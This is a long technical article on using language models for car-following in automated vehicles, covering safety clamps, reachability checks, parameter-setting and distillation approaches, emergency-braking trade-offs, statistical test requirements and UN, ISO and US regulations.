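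The proof also sets no realistic limit on braking. Theodosis and colleagues give a worst-case bound on acceleration that they call conservative. For the settings of one of their simulations, the bound is about 28 m/s², several times what tires can deliver. A follower already at its desired gap never brakes harder than its leader has braked, so the formula would require such hard braking only in extreme cases, such as when the leader stops dead in a crash. Theodosis and colleagues leave sensor errors and delays to future work, although vehicles stayed safe and string stable in a simulation with actuator lags of 0.05 to 0.15 seconds.

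Many conventional controllers lack this guarantee. For the ordinary linear version of the formula, Theodosis and colleagues prove safety when, among other conditions, the headway times the weight on the speed difference is at least 1. The cruise controller in the worked example has a headway of 1.5 seconds and a weight of 0.2, so its product is 0.3. An engineer can calculate this and raise the weight. A prompted model, however, has no equation in which the leader's speed could cancel, and no finite set of test prompts covers every situation.

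### A clamp on the command

The simplest way to keep a model's commands within safe limits is to check each one before it takes effect. The software calculates where both cars would be at the end of the decision cycle if the leader braked as hard as it can. It then uses the safe-distance formula to check whether the follower could still stop in time. If not, it lowers the acceleration to the highest value that passes, or brakes fully if none does.

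Suppose both cars in the worked example can brake at 6 m/s², the model outputs an acceleration command every half-second, and the command wrongly stays at +1 m/s² while the leader holds its speed.

| | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after the cycle if the leader brakes | 26.6 m | 23.8 m |
| Gap needed to stop in time | 23.0 m | 24.8 m |
| Result | Allowed | Cut to less than 0.5 m/s² |

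Each allowed command from the model runs for half a second and leaves the follower enough room for full braking. The next check starts from the resulting state, so the follower can always stop behind the leader, however bad the model's commands are.

The guarantee covers only collisions with the car ahead. It holds only if the follower starts at a safe gap, its brakes respond at once (or the calculation allows for their delay), and the values for the gap, the speeds and both cars' braking are correct. A clamp set for a dry road would let the follower get far too close on a wet one, and the software would not flag any command as unsafe.

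A clamp with hand-picked thresholds lacks even this guarantee. Qi and Guan's layer combines limits on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) with three escalating overrides, for low speeds, closing gaps and emergencies. It permits hard braking once the time to collision (TTC) is below two seconds. In the worked example, the TTC reaches that threshold at a gap of 10 m, when the follower would already need 14.6 m to stop behind a hard-braking leader. The thresholds suit the ring road's much lower speeds.

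### Checking every way to carry out an action

A clamp suits a single number. For a choice such as "slow down and stay in lane", Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use reachability analysis, which computes all the positions and speeds a car could reach within a given time. Their system works as follows:

1. A template describes the road, the car and the surrounding traffic in words, including the TTC. The prompt lists only the actions that the road layout allows.
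2. The language model ranks its three best actions. Each pairs a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action.
3. Software turns each action into a logical formula. "Accelerate", for instance, means that the acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² throughout.
4. Other formulas can add traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance and not braking abruptly without reason.
5. The software computes everything the car could reach while obeying the formulas, and removes every state that overlaps with space other vehicles might occupy. If nothing is left at some time step, it rejects the action and tries the next.
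6. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, which the software computes in parallel.

In one example, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s after the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. This failed because the set of reachable states became empty after 2.4 seconds, as the vehicle ahead could be occupying all of the remaining space. The second choice, to change lane at constant speed, also failed, but the third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed. When the traffic rules were added, this third choice failed too, because the car was already too close to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe plan then brought the car to a stop.

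An empty set proves that an action is unsafe, but a non-empty set is weaker evidence that the action is safe, because exact sets are generally impossible to compute and the software uses slightly larger ones. The long-term guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe plan. On a highway, that plan can end by handing control to a provably correct cruise controller, which again relies on a formula.

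Lin and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o in the highway simulator that Anvar and colleagues used, in three settings with different lanes and traffic densities. They compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver whose prompt includes stored experience. In the table, "likely" means that the check covered only the case where other cars held their speed, and "all possible" means that it covered everything they could do within set limits.

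| Controller | Runs without a collision, by setting | Time steps under fail-safe braking | Distance, lightest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | – | 117 m |
| Likely, no traffic rules | 83%, 73%, 83% | 7% | 114 m |
| Likely, with traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 25–26% | 84 m |
| All possible, no traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4–8% | 114 m |
| All possible, with traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 26–27% | 86 m |

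The second row shows that a check is of little use when it predicts other cars badly. In the lightest traffic, this version crashed more often than DiLu, which had no such check. The fail-safe plan couldn't always prevent a crash, because sometimes no safe action was left by then.

The perfect scores come from only nine minutes of driving in total, with ten starting scenes per setting, each run three times for six seconds. The guarantee does not depend on the amount of testing, but the tests were meant to show that the software matches the theory. Lin and colleagues also strengthened the simulator's braking for the fail-safe action. Their settings lower the target speed by 15 m/s with a response time constant of 0.6 seconds, which implies an initial deceleration of 25 m/s² unless something else in the simulator limits it, whereas the reachability check assumes at most 6 m/s².

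The check takes 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a small local model took 0.67 seconds, so the simulator must have paused for GPT-4o between decisions. The system falls back on the fail-safe plan when the model doesn't respond in time, so on a road, a car using GPT-4o would follow that plan much of the time.

The system also assumes accurate sensing. The simulator supplied the exact positions of the other vehicles, but a vehicle that real sensors miss does not appear in the forbidden space. Lin and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a real car.

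### Letting the model set only the parameters

In *CoMAL*, the language model adjusts only three settings of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while the desired time headway and the comfortable braking rate stay fixed. It gives no driving commands, so there are none for software to reject. According to Qi and Guan, the language model updates its settings once a second, while the IDM computes a new acceleration every tenth of a second. A change in the settings therefore affects the car's motion only through a formula that keeps correcting the gap to the vehicle ahead.

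The model-driven cars also exchange messages, agree on a strategy and take roles such as leader and follower. Their prompts include stored experience, so the system is few-shot.

On a ring with 22 cars, one model-guided car lowered the standard deviation of speed from 0.79 to 0.29 m/s, while the average speed stayed about the same. On a figure-eight road with 14 cars, one such car raised the average speed from 5.61 to 6.40 m/s. At a highway merge, model-guided cars raised the average from 6.40 m/s to between 6.59 and 8.83 m/s, depending on their share of the traffic. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning did far better at the merge, averaging 11 to 17 m/s, but mostly did worse on the figure-eight road when half or all of the cars were automated.

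The formula limits the damage a poor model can do, but it does not make the model's settings good. When half of the cars on the figure-eight road took settings from Qwen-7B, the smallest model tested, the average speed fell to 5.17 m/s, below that of plain IDM traffic. GPT-4o-mini did no better there once the researchers removed its stored experience or the discussion between cars.

*CoMAL* reports speeds but no collision counts, and offers no proof of safety. IDM has a good reputation for safety. Its closing-speed term makes it brake early and gently, and *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction* gives this as a reason for its extensive use in driver assistance. *Argus* (2025), a paper on safety assurance for automated driving, calls the formula well validated but limited in mitigating hazards. IDM also needs accurate gaps and speeds, and in an emergency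 it can command more braking than the car can deliver.

The formula also doesn't guarantee string stability for every set of parameters the model might choose. With the worked example's parameters, small disturbances fade in steady traffic at 20 m/s. If the model makes the seemingly cautious choice of lowering the maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.5 m/s², the two sides of the stability condition become 0.037 and 0.045, and disturbances grow. An engineer could work out in advance which combinations are stable and allow only those. Frequent switching between them would still need its own analysis, since the standard condition assumes fixed parameters.

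### Using the model as a teacher

The fourth approach uses a language model to train a small neural network, so the language model isn't needed while the car is driving. In Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning (KIDL), Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 car-following situations at random, each with a speed, a gap and a relative speed, and asked DeepSeek V2.5 for an acceleration five times per situation. They used the majority answer as the label for each situation and trained the network to reproduce the labels.

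The network takes three numbers and returns one, and software can calculate exactly how the output changes when an input changes slightly. The string-stability condition uses these rates of change, so it can be part of the training. One penalty enforces the rules on gap and closing speed described earlier, and another applies when the network fails the stability condition at any steady speed.

With only the first penalty, the network was string unstable at every steady speed. Wang and colleagues take this as a warning about using language models as car-following controllers. Their calculation is the nearest thing to a stability analysis of a language model's car-following, although the evidence is indirect because this network's accelerations differed from DeepSeek's by about 30%. Another version of the network matched DeepSeek more closely, but the calculation needs easily identified steady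 states, which only the first penalty ensures.

The second penalty made the network stable when its weight was high enough. At a weight of 0.6, the network matched human drivers best but was still unstable. At 0.9, it was slightly less accurate but stable at every steady speed. In a simulated line of 100 cars at 5 m/s, a brief slowdown by the leader then faded toward the back instead of growing, as it had without the penalty.

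On recorded traffic from three highways, the finished network had no collisions and an average gap error of 5.59 m. The best IDM fitted to just one of the highways also had no collisions, but its error was 6.22 m. An IDM fitted separately to each highway had the lowest error, 5.31 m.

The training secures string stability only near steady driving, with perfect sensors and no delay. It does not prove that the network avoids collisions. The training situations had relative speeds of at most 5 m/s, mostly under 2 m/s. If a leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower has not yet reacted, the relative speed passes 5 m/s in less than a second. The network is then extrapolating beyond its teacher's examples. More training situations would help, and a clamp could be added to the network's output, since the network runs fast enough.

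### Harsh braking and the car behind

A good enough safety layer prevents the follower from running into its leader, whatever the model outputs. It does not necessarily prevent traffic waves, which formed in the ring-road experiment under a layer that kept recorded collisions at zero. The layer's braking can also create a problem for the driver behind.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, describe their entry to a driving contest in the simulator AlpaSim. A vision-language model trained for driving plans the car's path every half-second. A separate module finds vehicles in the camera image, estimates the gap d and the closing speed c, and computes the braking needed to avoid contact:

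c² / (2g), where g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × c.

The module intervenes when the required braking exceeds 3 m/s² or when g falls to zero, and then brakes at 3 to 8 m/s². In the worked example, g is 25.5 m and the required braking is only 0.5 m/s², so the module does not intervene. If neither car changes speed, it brakes only once the gap has shrunk to about 8.7 m, although it forbids acceleration once the TTC is under three seconds. Intervening late avoids needless braking, but it means the module brakes hard when it does intervene.

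The team ran the same 150 scenes with and without the module, twice each.

| Scenes with | First run: without → with | Second run: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| A collision that was the car's fault | 35 → 12 | 33 → 10 |
| Another vehicle hitting the car from behind | 15 → 25 | 15 → 23 |

The module prevented many more collisions than it added, and the overall score rose. But for roughly every seven scenes in which it eliminated at-fault collisions, about three more scenes had a rear-end collision. The contest's scoring treats rear-end collisions as someone else's fault and only stops counting the car's progress. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt braking is a hazard in traffic. How well these results carry over to real roads depends on how the simulated cars behind react. Cars that replay recorded motion cannot brake in response, so they would exaggerate the increase in rear-end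 collisions, while perfectly alert ones would hide it.

The module also did not stop every front-end collision. In the first run, 12 scenes still had one. In six of these, the obstacle was about 2 m to the side and entered the module's 1.3 m detection corridor, which the team had narrowed to reduce false alarms, too late or not at all. Three scenes that had earned full marks without the module had an at-fault collision with it. The module's distance estimates assume flat ground, and the team tuned its thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

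Braking early and gently reduces the gap that the car behind needs to avoid a collision. Suppose the follower and the car behind it both drive at 20 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 6 m/s². The driver behind needs a gap of 38 m if the follower brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, but only 7 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². At a common following distance of 20 m, the driver behind would hit the follower only in the first case.

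A layer that intervenes only at the limit therefore turns the model's late decisions into hard braking. Lin and colleagues saw some of this too. With the check for all possible behavior and no traffic rules, the car complied with the rule against needless abrupt braking on 16 of 30 time steps in the lightest traffic, compared with 24 for DiLu, even though fail-safe braking did not count as a violation. The other cars in that simulator follow IDM and react at once, so sudden braking looks safer than it would be in front of a human driver.

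Safety layers could also check the gap behind and start braking earlier when it is short. This cannot always work, because with a stopped car ahead and a tailgater behind, there may be no braking rate that avoids both collisions.

### What the language model still adds

If the check guarantees that no permitted action causes a front-end collision, the absence of such collisions is not evidence that the model chooses safe actions, because random choices with the same check would also avoid them. The model is worth using only if it drives faster, more smoothly or more sensibly than a trivial controller behind that check.

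Lin and colleagues timed a version with no language model, which checks all 12 combinations of speed and lane actions in random order. This took longer than checking GPT-4o's three suggestions, but less time than GPT-4o needed to suggest them. They did not let this version drive, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o chose better among the safe actions than a simple rule would, such as "take the fastest action that passes". On a single lane there are only four speed actions, so the model can contribute very little.

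*CoMAL* offers better evidence that the model's decisions matter. Withholding the description of the traffic from the model reduced the average speed from 6.47 to 5.81 m/s on the figure-eight road with seven model-guided cars, so the model was using the description. But the benefit came from coordinating several cars around a junction, which is harder than keeping a distance from the car ahead. The paper does not test the same cars with one well-chosen set of IDM parameters fixed throughout.

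As a teacher, the language model can supply reasonable driving behavior where there are no local recordings to fit a formula to. Its advantage over an IDM fitted to another road was about 10%, and this disappeared once the IDM had data from the local road. Stronger language models may increase the advantage. Of the five that Wang and colleagues tried as teachers, GPT-4o produced the most accurate network and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the least accurate.

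The most distinctive contribution of language models here is probably that they can use information given in words. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, a language model estimates the road's grip from a user's description and outputs an uncertainty value, which is higher if the user sounds unsure or contradicts themselves. A separate estimator then corrects the estimate using measurements, and the safety calculation uses only numbers.

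The same arrangement would suit a clamp for car-following, which depends on an estimate of how well the car can brake but cannot interpret a warning about ice. A wrong reading from the model, such as good grip on a frozen road, could then undermine the guarantee. Engineers could avoid that by letting the model's reading lower the follower's assumed grip but never raise it. A mistake could then make the gap longer than necessary, but the clamp would stay at least as cautious as without the model.

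## What would have to be shown before use on the road

If a controller decides twice a second and one output in 100,000 is dangerous, it produces a dangerous output about every 14 hours of driving on average. Most of these would do no harm, because a single mistaken command to accelerate at 1 m/s² adds only half a metre per second to the car's speed before the next command replaces it. Mistakes with a lasting cause, such as a misread unit, are worse because they recur at every decision. Testers therefore cannot calculate the crash rate directly from the rate of bad outputs and have to measure both.

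### How much driving would be enough

By the rule of three, it takes three million kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a controller crashes less than once per million kilometres. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day at an average of 50 km/h, would need 75 days to drive that far. One crash would raise the required distance to about 4.7 million km.

One crash per million kilometres is an undemanding target. Fortune (2016) cites US government figures for 2013 of 2.29 million people injured and 32,028 killed in about 3 trillion miles of driving. That is one injury per 2.1 million km and one death per 151 million km. The figures are old, but US rates have not changed enough to affect the argument. If each of the controller's crashes injured one person, a crash every million kilometres would be about twice the 2013 injury rate. The national figures also include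 every kind of crash, while this controller is responsible only for car-following.

| What the test should show | Distance needed | Time for the 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one crash per million km | 3 million km, no crashes | 75 days |
| Fewer injuries per km than US drivers in 2013 | 6.3 million km, no injuries | 5 months |
| Fewer deaths per km than US drivers in 2013 | 452 million km, no deaths | 31 years |
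| The death rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 14.5 billion km | about 1,000 years |

The number in the last row is so large because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) reached similar numbers for self-driving cars. They estimated that the required distance is hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

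The safety engineer Peter Bishop replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) that testers could count crashes instead. From a rough reading of RAND's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as a human driver's. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. But this works only if the automated cars' crashes are no more severe than those of human drivers. A following car that rarely crashes but brakes very late when it does could hit the car ahead harder than a human driver would.

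Results from one version of a language model do not carry over to the next, and few providers are likely to keep one version available for 31 years.

### Testing the dangerous moments

Most highway kilometres are uneventful, so testers can avoid a great deal of driving by simulating only the moments that might lead to a crash. To get the crash rate per kilometre, they multiply how often each kind of moment occurs per kilometre by the probability that it ends in a crash, then add the results.

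Suppose recordings show an emergency, such as hard braking ahead or a close cut-in, once every 1,000 km. One crash per million kilometres then corresponds to one crash in 1,000 emergencies. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated emergencies without a crash would be enough, instead of three million kilometres of driving.

The saving in computing is just as large. With 15 seconds per emergency and two decisions a second, the 3,000 trials require 90,000 calls to the model. Qi and Guan's simulation needed three or four seconds per call, and at that speed the trials would take three to four days. Simulating the full three million kilometres would require 432 million calls, which would take roughly 40 to 55 years if run one after another.

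The shortcut assumes that the recordings give the right frequency of emergencies and that the simulated emergencies are as difficult as real ones. It also assumes that the simulated car can't brake harder than a real one, although some simulators described earlier allowed harder braking. Finally, the chosen emergencies have to cover every important way a crash can happen.

The assumption that ordinary driving needs little testing is especially weak for a language model. A conventional formula gives smooth, predictable commands behind a steady leader, so testers can reasonably concentrate on harder cases, but a language model can misread a number or return an unusable answer even in calm traffic. Ordinary driving therefore needs its own large test, which takes little computing because it can use single prompts rather than whole drives.

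### The rules that would apply

The rules depend on what the driver still has to do. If the driver steers and watches the road while the model controls the speed, the model acts as adaptive cruise control (ACC). The current edition of the ACC performance standard, ISO 15622 (ISO, 2018), requires the shortest available headway setting to be at least 0.8 seconds. At speeds above 8 m/s, the car must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, though it may offer longer ones too.

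An ACC system for the full speed range must also be able to stop behind a leader that brakes gradually from up to 10 m/s. The standard does not require any ACC system to react to stationary objects. These requirements are modest because a driver is there to take over. A new edition is in preparation, and DIN, the German standards body, invited comments on the draft until August 4, 2026 (*ISO/DIS 15622*, 2026).

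If the car also steers but the driver remains responsible, *UN Regulation No 171* from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) applies in countries that use it. The regulation, in force since September 2024, requires an emergency braking system that the driver-assistance system cannot switch off or suppress. The manufacturer must also document the system's limits and explain why any limit the system cannot detect does not make it unsafe. For example, a language model whose prompt contains only speeds and a gap cannot detect a slippery road.

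UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most specific requirements for car-following. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and at up to 130 km/h. It first took effect in January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties to it.

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving. Both require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers to demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and road trials. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to the official notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to it, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier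 estimate of about a month for both sets of rules. Countries can build the second set, Global Technical Regulation 26, into their national systems.

Both sets of new rules rely more on a "safety case" than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules also require an audited safety management system and monitoring after sale. In September 2026, officials were still reviewing the guidance on interpreting them. One open point is what "competent and careful" means. A British proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers either compare the system with a model of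 a reference driver or judge its behavior directly, provided they explain their choice.

The main US rule on this subject, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, was issued in 2024 and requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles by September 2029. AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that the system must brake at any forward speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h) when a collision with a lead vehicle is imminent. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) says that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left carmakers unsure whether the rule will take effect and in what form. Even if it does, it governs the emergency brake, not the controller that normally sets the speed.

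Three voluntary standards deal with how to argue that a system is safe, though none specifies a following distance. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with the situation, such as when a language model misjudges a gap. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 (first published in 2020) covers safety cases for autonomous products.

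### Headway, braking and cut-ins

Regulation 157 sets a minimum headway that rises with speed, from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.3 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, national traffic rules apply. The minimum gap at 30 km/h is 10.8 m, while the cars on Qi and Guan's crowded ring averaged 5.95 m. GPT-4's follower in the *GenFollower* example meets the requirement, with a gap of 11.8 m at a speed that requires 9.7 m. The requirement is easy to check, and ordinary code could enforce it.

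The system must also avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in too close. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap is 26.7 m, which gives the follower 1.6 seconds to respond if both cars brake equally hard, or 1.25 seconds if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s². Small models that run in the car could meet this limit, but the hosted models tested so far could not.

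Cut-ins leave less time. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed if the time to collision (TTC), measured as the car enters the lane, is more than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the closing speed. The first term is the part of the TTC used up while the follower brakes at 6 m/s² to match the other car's speed. The remaining 0.35 seconds is the time it has to respond.

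At the worked example's closing speed of 5 m/s, the threshold is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. If the follower takes half a second to respond, the gap shrinks by 2.5 m to 1.3 m. It needs 2.1 m for braking, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of 3 m/s. A controller that decides every half-second can therefore fail this test even if the model answers instantly.

But the requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A controller that monitors the neighboring lanes therefore has more than a second in total to respond. The prompts used by Chen and colleagues and by Qi and Guan describe only the lead vehicle, so a model using them would not get that early warning.

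The regulation requires the car to restore its following distance after a cut-in without braking harshly, except in an emergency, and to have a strategy for avoiding significant string instability. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would have trouble with this too, since it brakes hard in the worked example. The regulation also requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather, which a language model cannot do if its prompt omits the weather.

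Passing these tests would not be enough for approval under Regulation 157. The manufacturer also has to satisfy inspectors that the system meets the requirements in conditions the track and road tests do not cover. For a prompted model, the manufacturer can offer only more test results or the guarantee provided by a safety layer.

### A test programme in seven stages

The programme below combines these requirements with the test methods used in research on language-model driving. No standard prescribes it, and its numerical limits are proposals. The cheapest tests come first, so that a poor controller fails before anyone puts it in a car.

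| Stage | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input checks | 300,000 varied prompts, including changed gaps and speeds, other units and missing readings | No clearly wrong change in the command; missing readings always trigger the fallback |
| 2. Replay | Closed-loop driving behind recorded leaders, for minutes at a time | No collisions; headways at or above the legal minimum; results at least as good as IDM's |
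| 3. Emergencies | 3,000 simulated cases of hard braking, cut-ins and obstacles revealed when the leader changes lanes | No avoidable collision; no braking above 5 m/s² where gentler braking would do |
| 4. Lines of vehicles | At least 20 followers, at several speeds and headway settings | No disturbance larger at the back than at the front |
| 5. Hardware timing | Continuous operation on the car's own computer, including lost connections and heavy load | Every response within the time limit, or a fallback that takes over before it expires |
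| 6. Supervised track driving | A real car behind a soft dummy vehicle, with a trained driver | No contact and no necessary takeover; stopping distances that match the simulation |
| 7. Regression tests | Stages 1 to 5 again, and the hardest track tests, after any change of model, prompt or software | The same limits as the first time |

In the first stage, 300,000 prompts without a dangerous answer would show that such answers occur less than once in 100,000 decisions. That still allows a dangerous answer every 14 hours, so this stage can only rule out bad controllers. The same tests should be run on constant policies, which always give the same answer, and any test that a constant policy passes should not count.

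The emergencies in stage 3 correspond to the three critical scenarios in Regulation 157, which Alms and colleagues have examined in simulation. Testers should run them with the safety layer on and off. If the model crashes often without the layer, the car is relying on the layer to avoid collisions. Qi and Guan's fleet would have failed this check. Human-like drivers should follow the test car at normal distances so that testers can also count rear-end collisions.

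A correction that helps in stage 3 can cause a failure in stage 4. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) shows this for a conventional controller with a single sensitivity setting. The sensitivity must be above a certain value to avoid a collision, and that value rises as the headway gets shorter. It must also be below 2 divided by the headway, or 1.33 per second at a headway of 1.5 seconds, to keep disturbances from growing. With a prompt, the only option is to reword it and run both stages again.

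For the timing stage, *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) adds a useful term to the safe-distance rule, the gap that should remain once both cars have stopped. At a steady 20 m/s with a headway of 1.5 seconds, the gap is 30 m. If 2 m should remain at the end, the response can take at most 1.4 seconds. If the sensors and brakes need 0.4 seconds and the next decision may not start until 0.5 seconds after an event, the model's slowest answer can take at most 0.5 seconds.

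The measured delays then have to go back into the simulations of stages 3 and 4.

Track tests are still necessary because the rest of the car can make a sound command useless. In the 2021 study of acceleration limits, the researchers also drove a real car with openpilot software and changed its braking limit. With the tighter limit, the car did not slow down in time, and the driver had to take over at 10 m/s when the gap was already unsafe. The cause was a cap on the controller's output, the same kind of limit that researchers place on language models' commands.

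### Passing by luck

A statistical test can also fail a good controller. If the limit is one crash per 1,000 emergencies, a controller exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a crash, as intended. But a controller ten times safer still fails about a quarter of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, a manufacturer needs a controller far safer than the limit requires.

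After a failed test, a team may be tempted to adjust the prompt and try again, but each retry is another opportunity to pass by chance. If a team tries 20 prompts that all crash at the limiting rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Because prompts are quick to change, this could easily happen without anyone intending to cheat. The team should develop the prompt on one set of scenarios and run the final test once, on scenarios the team has never seen. If the prompt fails, the team needs a new set of scenarios to test the next one.

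### Can a general-purpose model be certified at all?

One view is that a language model can be certified as a component under a verified safety layer. The authority would assume that the model could output anything, and would examine the safety layer, sensors and brakes. Regulation 171 similarly requires an emergency brake that works whatever the assistance system does. The new UN rules are also technology-neutral, according to the University of Warwick's expert comment *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), so they do not automatically disqualify a language model.

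This argument is strong for collisions with the car ahead. But an approval also covers harsh braking, string instability and disruption to other traffic, so a manufacturer would still have to address how the model normally drives.

Opponents argue that regulators cannot certify a controller whose behavior no one can specify. Type approval depends on every car sold behaving like the one tested. A hosted model can change without notice, and even an unchanged one may give different answers to the same prompt. At a UN meeting in 2022, France's expert stressed the need to check that AI systems work properly. The motoring federation FIA preferred AI built for a single task, which it called a conservative position, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A later UN proposal, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, states that approval authorities have no frame of reference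 for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions.

That proposal also shows that the problem is wider than language models. Manufacturers already present vehicles in which AI performs such functions, and nobody can write a full specification of a neural network that recognizes pedestrians either. Frequent updates are also manageable. UN guidance on AI in vehicles, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends against updates that significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. A carmaker could comply by installing one fixed version of the model in the car.

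For plain car-following, fixing the model version would let engineers specify the controller's behavior completely. Suppose the software gives the model only three numbers, rounded to allow 300 gaps, 80 follower speeds and 80 leader speeds. That makes 1.92 million possible prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, engineers could run them all in about 11 weeks at three or four seconds per call, or much faster in parallel, and check every command in the resulting table.

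At that point the table could control the car without the model. The objection about unspecified behavior is therefore strongest for the inputs a language model is most useful for handling, which are those nobody can list in advance, such as a description of an unusual hazard or a passenger's request. A safety layer can contain the model's mistakes in those cases, but tests cannot cover all such inputs.

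Another way around the dispute is to have the language model write the controller. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) describes a process in which models generate ACC software and revise it until it passes automatic checks. The requirements come mainly from ISO 15622. On average, the code needed two rounds to pass the structure and compilation checks, 4.3 to pass the checks on coding rules and eight to pass the unit tests, which run individual parts of the program. The result is ordinary code that an authority can read and test in the usual way, and it does not change when the provider updates the model.
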